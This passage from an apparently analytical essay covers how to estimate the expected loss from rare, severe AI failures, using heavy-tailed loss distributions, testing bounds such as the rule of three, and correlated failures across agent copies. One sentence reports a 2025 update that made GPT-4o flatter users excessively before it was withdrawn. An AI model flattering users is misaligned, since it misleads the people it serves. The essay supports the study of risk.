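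An upper limit at least errs in the safer direction. In *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, Painsky (2022) derives an upper limit on the probability of the most likely kind of event missing from a sample, even when the number of kinds is unknown. For 10,000 tests, his formula gives 95% confidence that no unseen flaw has a reach probability above about one in 1,000. If the worst possible loss is $1 billion, any one unseen flaw could then contribute up to about $1 million per use. The rare flaw contributes $100, so the limit holds but is about 10,000 times the actual figure.

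Together, these methods leave a range from $4 to $1 million per use. Better calculations can't narrow it much, because 10,000 ordinary tests provide almost no information about a flaw that occurs once in 10 million uses.

### Counting undiscovered requirements

*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to bring severity into testing. It studies mathematical models of systems, such as network protocols, whose behaviour depends on uncertain conditions like packet loss. Each model has several requirements, such as keeping the chance of reaching an error state below a threshold. A computer can identify approximately which conditions make each requirement fail.

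Let qⱼ be the probability that a randomly drawn set of conditions violates requirement j, and let wⱼ be the requirement's severity weight. After k random tests, the score R_k is the total weight of the requirements whose violations no test has found. Its average is

E[R_k] = Σ wⱼ × (1 − qⱼ)ᵏ

Testers choose a target and stop at the smallest k that brings this average down to it. The rule works even if one test can expose several violations, because the average doesn't depend on how the violations overlap. A second term allows for violations that the computer's approximation may have missed.

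Chi and colleagues call the score "residual risk", but they say clearly that it counts requirements. The formula for expected loss also includes p, the chance that the next use triggers the flaw. The score omits p, so an undiscovered violation adds the same amount whether users will encounter it every day or once in a million years.

If each of the 101 flaws counts as a violated requirement and every weight is 1, the score after 10,000 tests is 37.8, and the rare flaw accounts for less than 3% of it. The weights can't exceed 1, so a tester who wants them to reflect severity would give the rare flaw a weight of 1 and each common flaw a weight of one millionth. This seems much better, because nearly all of the new score of 0.999 comes from the rare flaw.

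But suppose the system has another $1 billion flaw, with a reach probability of one in a trillion. That flaw adds a tenth of a cent to the expected loss per use but doubles the score. If the target is 0.1, the stopping rule now requires about 2.3 trillion tests.

A tester could fix this by making the weights proportional to s × p instead of s. In the original example, the rare flaw would have a weight of 1 and each common flaw a weight of 0.001. The score would be 1.0358, and multiplying it by $100 would give the expected loss of $103.58. The cap of 1 on the weights is therefore harmless if the tester knows the largest value of s × p to divide by.

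A more serious limitation is that testers need a list of requirements and the probability of violating each one. If the list covers only the 100 common flaws, with weights of 1 and a target of 0.1, testers following the rule would stop after about 69,000 tests. The expected loss would still be about $99 per use because the list omits the rare flaw. A general requirement such as "never lose more than $1 million" would cover that flaw, but testers would still have to find out how often the system violates the requirement.

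The experiments don't test how the method handles rare, severe failures. Chi and colleagues used ten families of standard models with 28 requirements in total, set every weight to 1 and chose a target of 0.1. The rule required only 9 to 13 tests because each violation had at least roughly a one in four chance of appearing in any test. After ten tests, the average scores were below the calculated limits for all ten families, so the method works in that setting.

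They also checked 256 random sets of conditions for violations that the approximation had missed. They found none for 27 of the 28 requirements, which puts an upper limit of about 3% on the probability of a missed violation. That limit may be fine for comparing protocols, but the check could easily miss a flaw with a reach probability of one in 10 million.

### What to test next

After 10,000 tests of the system with 101 flaws, testers using different measures would do very different things.

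| Measure | Value after 10,000 tests | What a tester relying on it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 0.37% | Run more ordinary tests, which soon reduce it |
| Severity-weighted estimate | Usually about $4 per use | Stop, if $4 is acceptable |
| Chi and colleagues' score, common flaws only, all weights 1 | 36.8 | Run 59,000 more tests, then stop |
| Chi and colleagues' score, all 101 flaws, all weights 1 | 37.8 | Run 23 million more tests |
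| Chi and colleagues' score, all 101 flaws, weights proportional to severity | 0.999 | Run 23 million more tests |
| True expected loss | $103.58 per use | Look for the rare flaw in some other way |

The two versions with all 101 flaws require the same number of tests because the rare flaw takes so long to find that the common ones hardly matter by then. No real tester would have the information in the last row, but it shows what a good estimate would lead to.

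Even someone who knew the true expected loss shouldn't simply run more ordinary tests, because they would still mostly find flaws that cause small losses. Developers can remove a flaw only after a test triggers it, so the next test reduces the expected loss by Σ s × p² × (1 − p)ⁿ on average. The common flaws contribute about $0.00037 of that reduction and the rare flaw only $0.00001, even though the rare flaw accounts for nearly all the expected loss.

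Testing where severe harm is possible would be better. Suppose the rare flaw can only occur in very large transactions, which make up one in 1,000 uses. Within that group, its probability is one in 10,000, so 10,000 tests on large transactions have a 63% chance of finding it, compared with 0.1% for the same number of ordinary tests. To estimate the expected loss across all uses, the testers must divide the result by 1,000, because only one in 1,000 real uses is a large transaction. If the flaw appears once in the 10,000 tests, the estimate is $1 billion / 10,000 / 1,000, or $100 per use.

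This depends on guessing correctly where the severe flaws are. Bubeck and colleagues offer a way to divide tests among several guesses. In their power-grid problem, engineers have only minutes to simulate what can be more than 100,000 possible events. They have several sources of events that might be dangerous. The method scores each source by dividing the number of dangerous events seen exactly once by the number of draws, then adding a bonus for sources that have had few draws. It takes the next test from the source with the highest score.

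Testers of an AI agent could do the same with past invoices, invoices with altered amounts and attacks written by security staff, counting only failures that could cost more than $1 million. The results would show which source is still producing new severe failures. To estimate how often those failures occur in real use, the testers would also need to know how often real inputs resemble the ones from each source.

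### When severe flaws are rarer

The example assumes that the worst flaw is also the rarest. Bubeck and colleagues say this is the usual pattern in power grids, where dangerous events are very rare compared with harmless ones. There are two reasons to expect the same pattern in AI systems.

Developers look harder for severe flaws and repair them sooner. Suppose a severe flaw and a mild one each have a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in a test, and developers run 100,000 tests for the severe flaw but 10,000 for the mild one. The mild flaw has a 37% chance of going undetected, and the severe flaw about one in 22,000. The severe flaws that remain after such a search will mostly have a very low chance of appearing in any one test. Developers are also more likely to leave a frequent flaw in place if it is only a nuisance.

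Second, severe harm often requires several things to go wrong at once. An agent might lose $10 million only if it misreads an amount, a spending limit fails, and a reviewer misses the mistake. If each happens once in 100 uses and they are independent, all three happen together once in a million uses. This estimate depends heavily on independence. If an outage also disables both the limit and the review once in every 1,000 uses, the loss becomes about eleven times as likely.

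Severe flaws are not always rarer than mild ones. An attacker will look for the costliest flaw. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker who knows how to trigger the $1 billion flaw, its reach probability rises a hundredfold and its expected loss becomes about $10,000 per use. Some severe failures, such as a slow leak of confidential records, are also hard to notice, so they may go unfixed for longer than a harmless crash that users report the same day. And a system may make more mistakes on important tasks if those tasks are also unusual or difficult.

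Whichever pattern holds, it is a mistake to multiply an average probability by an average severity. For any group of flaws,

average of (p × s) = (average p) × (average s) + covariance of p and s

The covariance is negative if severe flaws tend to be rarer and positive if they tend to be more frequent. Leaving it out is safe only if it is close to zero.

In the example with 101 flaws, the covariance is negative. Before testing, the total failure rate is about 1%, and the average severity across the flaws is about $9.9 million. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of $99,000 per use, which is 900 times the true figure of $110. An analyst who averaged the severities of the failures seen in testing would almost certainly get $1,000, which gives an expected loss of $10, one eleventh of the true figure. The correct average is the severity per failure in real use, about $11,000, but the analyst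 would have to know about the rare flaw to calculate it.

A positive covariance between probability and severity can arise even within a single flaw. Suppose an agent sometimes pays an invoice twice. Of its payments, 99.9% are for $1,000 and 0.1% are for $1 million, so the average is about $2,000. It duplicates one in 10,000 of the small payments but one in 100 of the large ones, because their invoices have unusual formats. Multiplying its overall error rate, about 0.011%, by the average payment gives an expected loss of 22 cents per payment. The true expected loss is $10.10, about 46 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the large payments.

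Analysts can avoid most of this error by dividing failures into bands of similar severity, multiplying probability by severity within each band, and adding the results. In the duplicate payment example, small payments contribute about 10 cents per use and large ones $10. This method requires a separate failure rate for large payments, which is hard to estimate because a random sample of 10,000 payments will include only about ten large ones.

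## Testing whether a few extreme losses dominate the total

When a few extreme losses make up most of the total, the severity band that matters most may contain no recorded failures. Analysts can check for this by studying how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Banks and insurers have done so for decades, but the record of losses from AI is short and patchy, so much of the evidence comes from other fields.

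### The Pareto distribution

The usual model for heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution. It has two parameters, the smallest loss θ (theta) and the tail index α. The chance that a loss X exceeds some amount x, known as the survival function, is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α for x ≥ θ

Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000. If α is 1, one loss in 10 exceeds $10,000 and one in 100 exceeds $100,000. If α is 2, only one in 100 exceeds $10,000 and one in 10,000 exceeds $100,000.

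The mean is αθ/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The variance, which measures how widely losses spread around the mean, is finite only if α is above 2. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the rule that the average of Xⁿ is infinite whenever α is n or less. Any actual set of losses has a finite average, but if the mean is infinite, that average never settles on a fixed value, however many losses we collect.

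The tail index also determines how much of the total the worst losses hold. A fraction q of losses exceeds the amount θ × q^(−1/α), and the losses above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold. Multiplying q by this average and dividing by the overall mean gives

share of the total held by the worst fraction q = q^((α − 1)/α)

| Tail index α | Mean, if the smallest loss is $1,000 | Share held by the worst 1% | Share held by the worst 0.01% |
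|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,500 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | $2,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | 22% | 5% |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | 66% | 43% |

At α = 1.1, the largest 0.01% of losses account for 43% of the expected total. At α = 1 or below, the expected total is infinite, so this share is undefined.

### Why sample averages usually fall short

With heavy-tailed losses, a very large total most likely comes from one very large loss rather than several moderately large ones. Mathematicians call this the single-big-jump principle. For two Pareto losses with α = 1.1 and a smallest loss of $1,000, the chance that at least one exceeds $10 million is about 11,000 times the chance that both exceed $5 million. For two quantities that follow a bell curve, an extreme total usually comes from both being fairly high.

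A sample's average is therefore too low until the sample includes a very large loss. With α = 1.1, the true mean is $11,000. Half of all sets of 1,000 losses contain nothing above about $745,000, yet losses above that level account for 52% of the mean. A typical set of 1,000 losses averages only about $6,100. With a million losses, the typical average is about $8,400, still nearly a quarter below the true mean.

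For α between 1 and 2, the chance that the average of a large sample falls below the true mean approaches 1/α, which is 67% at α = 1.5 and 91% at α = 1.1. The other 9% of samples at α = 1.1 contain an enormous loss and overshoot the mean, sometimes by a lot. An analyst with one sample should therefore expect the average to be too low, as with the severity-weighted estimate for the system with 101 flaws.

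### How a cap can decide the answer

Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, despite the common objection that no real loss is infinite. They accept that the amount of money in the world is finite. An analyst can always get a finite mean by bounding the losses, they say, but the results may then vary with the bound or mislead.

The arithmetic shows how much they can vary. If no loss counts for more than a cap c, and α isn't exactly 1, the mean becomes

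capped mean = θ × [1 + ((c/θ)^(1 − α) − 1) / (1 − α)]

With a smallest loss of $1,000, this gives:

| Severity cap | Mean at α = 0.7 | Mean at α = 1.1 | Mean at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $24,100 | $5,990 | $1,999 |
| $10 million | $50,500 | $7,020 | $2,000 |
| $100 million | $103,000 | $7,840 | $2,000 |
| $1 billion | $208,000 | $8,490 | $2,000 |
| None | Infinite | $11,000 | $2,000 |

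The cap has almost no effect on the mean at α = 2, but at α = 0.7 each tenfold rise in the cap roughly doubles the mean, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Two analysts who agree about every recorded loss can therefore get means that differ by a factor of eight if one caps losses at $1 million and the other at $1 billion. Only about six losses in 100,000 reach the $1 billion cap, but they account for 30% of the capped mean.

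Losses sometimes have a real upper limit, such as the balance of the account an agent can pay from. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, study losses whose range is limited but so wide that the data alone could suggest an infinite mean. They use a logarithm to transform the losses so that the upper limit disappears, study the tail of the transformed losses with extreme value theory, and then reverse the transformation to get a finite mean. This is smoother than cutting the distribution off at the limit. But someone still has to specify the limit, which is hard to do when an agent publishes software used by millions of people.

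### Four checks and how they fail

Analysts who have a list of losses in dollars, and not just ordinal ratings, can check it for a heavy tail in several ways.

A common starting point is to plot the share of losses above each amount, with both axes on logarithmic scales. Pareto losses fall along a straight line with slope −α, while thin-tailed losses curve downwards increasingly steeply. The right-hand end of the plot matters most, but it consists of a few points that vary widely by chance. With α = 1.1 and 50 losses of at least $1,000, the largest could easily be anywhere from $13,000 to $520,000. A log-normal distribution, whose mean is always finite, can also look nearly straight over the range that a few dozen losses cover.

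The Hill estimator calculates α from the k largest losses. It averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of those k losses, then takes the reciprocal. Analysts repeat the calculation for different values of k and look for a range where the estimate is stable. Chen and Wang suggest a k of roughly 1% to 5% of the sample. In their example of wildfire-fighting costs in Alberta, the estimate stabilizes at about 0.85. They also mention AT&T share-price data for which the estimate has no stable range.

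For an AI developer with 100 recorded incidents, the top 1% to 5% is only one to five losses. With 1,000 incidents, the top 5% is 50 losses, and the typical error in the estimate of α is about α/√50. If the true α is 1.1, the estimate could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1.4, so the data would be consistent with both an infinite mean and a mean of $3,500. Ruling out an infinite mean would take around 465 losses in the tail, or more than 9,000 in total. The method can also be unreliable when losses depend on each other, as they would if a single flaw caused a run of incidents.

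Analysts can also plot the mean excess, which is the average amount by which losses above a threshold exceed it, across a range of thresholds. For Pareto losses with α above 1, the mean excess equals the threshold divided by α − 1, so the plot is a rising straight line. At α = 1.1, losses above $100,000 exceed that threshold by $1 million on average. If losses are thin-tailed, the plot is flat or falls. At high thresholds, however, the average covers only two or three losses. The check also fails when a warning is most needed, because if the true mean is infinite, the mean excess is infinite at every threshold and a plot of finite sample averages can't show whether the model fits.

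The ratio of the largest loss to the total can be calculated without fitting a model. As losses accumulate, it shrinks towards zero if the mean is finite, but not if α is below 1. At α = 0.7, the total averages only about 3.3 times the largest loss, even in a very large sample. In a small sample, however, a high ratio is weak evidence of a heavy tail. Among ten losses from an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, the largest makes up 29% of the total on average.

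Finally, analysts can remove the largest loss and fit the distribution again. Suppose a company has 20 losses of at least $1,000, the largest being $400,000. A standard fit to all 20 might give α = 0.95, which implies an infinite mean. Without the largest loss, the same method could give α = 1.27 and a mean of $4,750. Such a change shows that the estimate depends on one event, but it doesn't show which fit is right. Analysts should report both fits and shouldn't prefer the second, because removing the largest loss always makes the tail look thinner.

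A more basic weakness of all four checks is that they use only losses that have already happened. In the system with 101 flaws, 10,000 tests typically produce about 100 failures costing $1,000 each. The largest is 1% of the total, removing it barely changes the total, and every plot suggests a thin tail. But one failure in 100,000 costs $1 billion. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) gives a related mathematical limit for Pareto losses when we know only that their mean is finite. With N observations, we can't generally claim to estimate the average loss in the worst fraction of cases if that fraction is smaller than some constant divided by N. From a hundred losses, we may learn something about the worst 1% of cases, but we learn very little about the worst 0.01%.

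These checks can therefore give a reason to worry, but a clean result from a small sample is weak reassurance.

### Tail indices in fields with loss data

Fields with longer records have often found very heavy tails. Chen and Wang collect these estimates, among others:

| Type of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
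| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |

Operational losses are probably among the closest comparisons for losses from AI agents in business. They come from failed processes, mistaken or dishonest staff, and broken systems. The estimates in the table come from Moscadelli's 2004 study of eight lines of banking business. Six of the eight tail indices were below 1, but only two were statistically significantly below it, so even bank regulators' data left it unclear whether most of the means were infinite. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, examine what such heavy tails imply for banks, including for the belief that spreading risks makes them safer.

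Pooling independent losses does not always reduce risk. Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) that if independent Pareto losses have infinite means, their average is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level. At very high levels, averaging n losses with tail index α multiplies that probability by about n^(1 − α). For 100 losses, an extreme average is about four times as likely as an extreme single loss if α = 0.7, but a hundredth as likely if α = 2. An insurer that shares equally in the losses of 100 independent AI companies may therefore take on more risk than one that bears all of one company's losses.

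These figures don't represent losses in general. Chen and Wang chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models are useful, and they call the selection subjective. They also note that returns on financial assets typically have finite means. Because records of disasters tend to exist in fields that have had disasters, the published indices may also overstate how heavy the tails are in a field nobody has studied yet.

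### A power law that failed its test

Another comparison comes from decentralised finance, where financial services run as programs on blockchains and a flaw in the code can let an attacker take everything a program holds. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) studies 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026, focusing on 601 technical exploits that an emergency mechanism, such as a pause or a freeze, could in principle have limited. These exploits caused $9.6 billion in losses.

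Elem and Talmon report that the losses follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.33, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov result they cite as confirmation (D = 0.150, p < 0.001) is evidence against the fit. D is the largest gap between the share of losses below any given amount and the share that the fitted curve predicts, here 15 percentage points. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the losses did follow the curve, so a small p-value counts against the curve. With 601 losses, a gap of more than about six points would be surprising.

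So on the usual reading of the test, the result counts against the claim it is meant to support. Elem and Talmon don't explain how they fitted the curve or specify whether 1.33 is the exponent of the survival function or of the probability density. The density's exponent is larger by one, so if 1.33 is the density's exponent, the tail index would be only 0.33 and the mean would be infinite.

The losses are still very unequal. Fewer than 50 of the 601 exploits account for about 80% of the money lost. A Pareto distribution with α = 1.33 would put only about 54% in the worst 50, so the losses are more concentrated than the reported exponent implies. An exponent of about 1.1 would fit better, but the failed test is a reason not to trust any single Pareto curve for the whole range. The 80% figure doesn't depend on a model, and it matters more than the exponent for deciding where to spend effort.

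The study's choice of incidents matters even more. Elem and Talmon set aside ten "systemic failures", including the collapses of the Terra cryptocurrency and the exchange FTX, because no emergency pause could have prevented them. That is sensible for a study of emergency pauses, but those ten cases account for $61.8 billion, or 78% of the losses from all 705 incidents. The average loss is $16 million for the 601 exploits and $112 million for the full set. Using the $16 million average to estimate losses from every kind of failure would therefore omit most of the losses.

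### What the AI record shows

No comparable set of dollar losses exists for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how insurers could cover AI agents, contains the most ambitious attempt to measure a trend. It compares growth in incidents with growth in use between 2023 and 2025.

The analysis, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines four measures of incidents: reports in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits about generative or frontier AI. The OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures cover events such as banned accounts and content reported to child-protection authorities. Its estimate of AI use combines five measures, including how many people use ChatGPT and Gemini, how much text models process, and how much businesses spend on access to models, which counts double. The analysts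 divided each measure by its 2023 value where one existed, then averaged them.

Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. The direction hardly depends on which measures the analysts include. They repeated the calculation leaving out one or two measures at a time and found a clear fall in 44 of 45 versions.

The size of the fall is much less certain. Trout and colleagues concede that three annual figures can't establish a statistical trend, that some data for 2023 are missing, and that the incident index mixes actual harms with allegations and with misuse that companies stopped. Media attention can inflate the number of reports, while incidents may go unreported as AI becomes routine. They suspect that underreporting is the larger effect, which would make the fall look steeper than it is. Counting prevented harms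 could make it look smaller. In the only comparison that takes incidents and use from the same company, OpenAI's moderation actions fell by just 12.5% relative to its daily messages from 2024 to 2025, although the company may have become better at detecting violations.

Even if the 80% fall is real, a fivefold increase in average severity would cancel it. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio gives no information about how losses are distributed.

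They rely on individual cases to assess severity. They contrast a 2022 case, in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, with a 2025 lawsuit against Google. That suit concerns false statements generated by an AI search feature, which allegedly cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also cite wrongful-death suits that they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions. They conclude that the largest losses per incident appear to be rising.

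The tail of AI losses may well be getting heavier, since people now give AI systems more consequential work, but a few prominent cases can't establish this. Lawsuits are allegations, and the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if new incidents are no more dangerous than old ones. For Pareto losses, the typical maximum grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of losses. The incident index rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level. At α = 1.1, that increase alone would make the typical largest loss of the year about 3.3 times as large. To show that the tail was getting heavier, researchers would need many losses in dollars from each year. Trout and colleagues say only that the distribution could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control extreme risks.

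### Theoretical routes to a heavy tail

When there isn't enough data, researchers can ask whether AI failures have a mechanism that would produce heavy tails. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes one based on catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when a condition passes a threshold. In this model, an AI system stays near a safe state and causes no loss until some varying quantity, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, passes the threshold. The system then jumps to a different state, and the loss may be very large.

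Whether this yields a Pareto tail depends on what happens close to the threshold. If the loss is proportional to 1/d^m, where d is the distance past the threshold, it grows without limit as d approaches zero. If small values of d are also about equally likely, the chance of a loss above y is roughly proportional to y^(−1/m), which is a Pareto tail with index 1/m. With m = 2, the index is 0.5 and the mean is infinite.

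Perrier's worked example, called a fold, behaves differently. The change in the system's state grows like the square root of d, so it is small just past the threshold and large only far beyond it. Extreme losses then require extreme values of the underlying quantity. If that quantity has an upper limit, so does the loss, and the crossing doesn't create a heavy tail by itself. Perrier also treats the probability of a very large loss as nearly the same as the probability of crossing the threshold. The two can't stay close as the size of the loss increases, because the first falls towards zero and the second stays fixed. Perrier calls the model a toy and presents no data, so the paper is best taken as a suggestion about where to look.

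Cascading errors are a simpler example. Suppose each mistake by one agent causes, on average, r further mistakes by agents that rely on its output. If r is below 1, a single mistake leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) mistakes in total, which is 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99. If conditions vary so that r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that this average exceeds n is 1/n, so the average follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Chen and Wang make the same point with the number 1/U, which has an infinite mean even though U itself is never extreme and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

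Because data on AI's effects are scarce, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) suggests borrowing distributions from similar processes. To model an AI-controlled warehouse robot, an analyst might start with the known performance of ordinary warehouse robots, then add a small probability ε that the outcome comes from a heavy-tailed distribution instead. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, and revise them as data arrive. This is a reasonable way to explore how a rare disaster would affect a plan, but the heavy tail in the result comes from the analyst's own assumption.

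### A thousand copies with one flaw

Totals can also be heavy-tailed when each loss is small. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the copies fail independently, the company can expect about one failure a day. If they are identical and all receive the same input, such as a faulty price feed, either all of them fail or none do, but the average is still about one failure a day.

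| | Independent copies | Identical copies, same input |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of at least 10 failures in a day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a day | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

If each failure costs $10,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a day for both companies. The company with independent copies loses roughly that amount on an ordinary day. The company with identical copies usually loses nothing, but about once every three years it loses $10 million in a day. It also gets less warning, because there is a 69% chance that its first year passes without a failure, and its records would then look better than those of the company with independent copies.

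Partial independence reduces the risk that all the copies fail together, but doesn't eliminate it. If only a tenth of each copy's failures come from the shared cause, the average is still about one failure a day, and the chance that all the copies fail together drops to 1 in 10,000 a day, or about once in 27 years. With fully independent copies, it would effectively never happen.

Trout and colleagues find many shared causes of failure in the AI industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold more than 80% of the market for the models that other companies build on. A bad update by one of them could reach thousands of customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and withdrew it about a week later. Shared cloud services, popular software tools and attacks that work on many models can also connect failures that look separate.

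Failure may be less than total for several reasons. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers also replace much of the software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect nearly all AI agents, but none has yet caused a major loss. However, a backup is more useful against an outage than against a plausible wrong answer, because the company has to notice a problem before it can switch.

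A per-payment limit that does much to bring one agent closer to a low-stakes setting is therefore not enough for a fleet. If the limit is $10,000 and 1,000 copies each make one mistaken payment, the total loss can still reach $10 million. To estimate the tail correctly, analysts should count all failures from one shared cause as a single loss. If they record 1,000 separate losses of $10,000 instead, every check for a heavy tail will miss the problem.

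### When the worst losses can't dominate

Neither Trout and colleagues nor Perrier, in either paper, fits a tail index to actual AI losses. The case that AI harm is heavy-tailed therefore rests mostly on inference from other fields, supported by some striking incidents and plausible mechanisms. The inference is strongest for agents that can move money or change important software, because their failures would cause the same kinds of loss that banks and cyber insurers already record. It is much weaker for programs that draft routine letters or recommend films.

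In many uses, the largest possible loss is too small for extreme losses to dominate the total. For the worst 1% of losses to make up half the total, they must be 99 times as large, on average, as the rest. Suppose a customer-service agent can refund at most $500, and its ordinary mistakes cost $50 on average. Even if every loss in the worst 1% were $500, together they would make up only about 9% of the total. The company could then estimate its expected loss quite well from an ordinary sample of a few hundred mistakes.

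This argument relies on the system's permissions, so it works even when there are too few losses to fit any distribution. But the limit has to cover the total loss one flaw can cause before someone stops it. If the agent could repeat the same wrong refund 20,000 times over a weekend, the largest loss would be $10 million, and the $500 limit on each refund would not usefully bound the tail. A daily limit of $5,000 on the agent's total refunds, enforced outside the agent and across all its copies, would keep the weekend's loss to $10,000.

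## Allowing for severe failures that testing has never shown

If an enforced limit keeps the largest possible loss small, ordinary tests can give a good estimate of the expected loss. Many systems have no such limit, and most of their risk may come from failures that nobody has seen. Often the developer's main evidence is a long run of realistic tests without a severe failure. That record can rule out frequent severe failures, but to put the same bound on expected loss, a company that fears a $1 billion loss needs ten million times as many clean tests as one that fears a $100 loss.

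### The rule of three

Suppose each test has the same chance p of triggering a severe failure. All n tests then pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After n clean tests, we can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit is about 3 in 10,000. To claim with the same confidence that p is below 1 in 10 million, we would need about 30 million clean tests.

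Severity enters through the loss that people are willing to accept. If a failure costs s and the company accepts an expected loss of at most L per use from it, p must be below L/s, so

clean tests needed ≈ 3 × s / L

If L is $1, a $100 failure requires 300 clean tests, a $10 million failure requires 30 million, and a $1 billion failure requires 3 billion.

The 95% means that if p were above the limit, the method would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the limit, which would also depend on what we believed before testing. A clean record also can't show that no flaw exists. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that, even after a year of automated testing without a discovery, nobody can claim with any degree of confidence that a program has no vulnerability. Testers can only put an upper limit on how often real use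 would trigger one.

Like the Good–Turing estimate, the rule assumes that tests are independent and realistic, and that testers recognise a severe failure when it happens. If the checking program detects only one severe failure in ten, testers need ten times as many tests. They also need more tests for one statement to cover many kinds of failure. Painsky gives the standard correction, which replaces 3 with the natural logarithm of 20 times the number of kinds. For 100 kinds, that is 7.6, so 10,000 tests with no severe failures put the rate of each kind below 7.6 in 10,000.

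A single failure in n tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, if the developers leave the system alone. Usually they repair it, and the earlier tests then apply to a version no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time. This problem is probably worse for AI models, because retraining to remove one failure can change behaviour on unrelated tasks.

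### The limits of reliability testing

Designers of aircraft systems faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testers should expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure if they run one copy, or 114 years if they run 10,000. Under the rule of three, they would need three times as much testing, with no failures.

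Engineers had hoped to avoid this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement as developers repair successive flaws. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd flaw alone would take about 340,000 years, because each flaw tends to be harder to find than the last.

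Littlewood and Strigini show the same slowdown in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time to failure. After 130, they had run it for 70 times the updated estimate.

A developer's track record provides only limited assurance about its next system. If a company's last eight systems all met a very strict standard, and we knew nothing else, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next one a (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 90% chance of meeting it. That leaves a 10% chance of missing it, which is far too high if a miss could lead to catastrophe.

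Testing can still be useful for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system acts only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. Many AI agents are closer to this case than to a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. At ten cents a run, 30 million simulated runs of the payments agent would cost $3 million, which a large bank might consider reasonable.

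In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but reply that the main doubt then moves to the simulation and the program that checks the answers. Thirty million simulated invoices will not reveal flaw B if the simulator never produces the misprint that triggers it. Littlewood and Strigini also say they did not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

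Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can put an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures, but says this limit is too high for systems like avionics. For an AI system, the practical questions are whether developers can run 3s/L tests and whether the simulation is good enough to justify running them.

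### A best guess after a clean record

The rule of three gives an upper limit, but a sum of expected losses needs a best guess. Bayesian statistics provides one by starting with a prior, a set of beliefs about p held before testing, and updating it with the results. The simplest prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After t clean tests, we weight each value by its chance of producing that record, (1 − p)ᵗ, and take the average:

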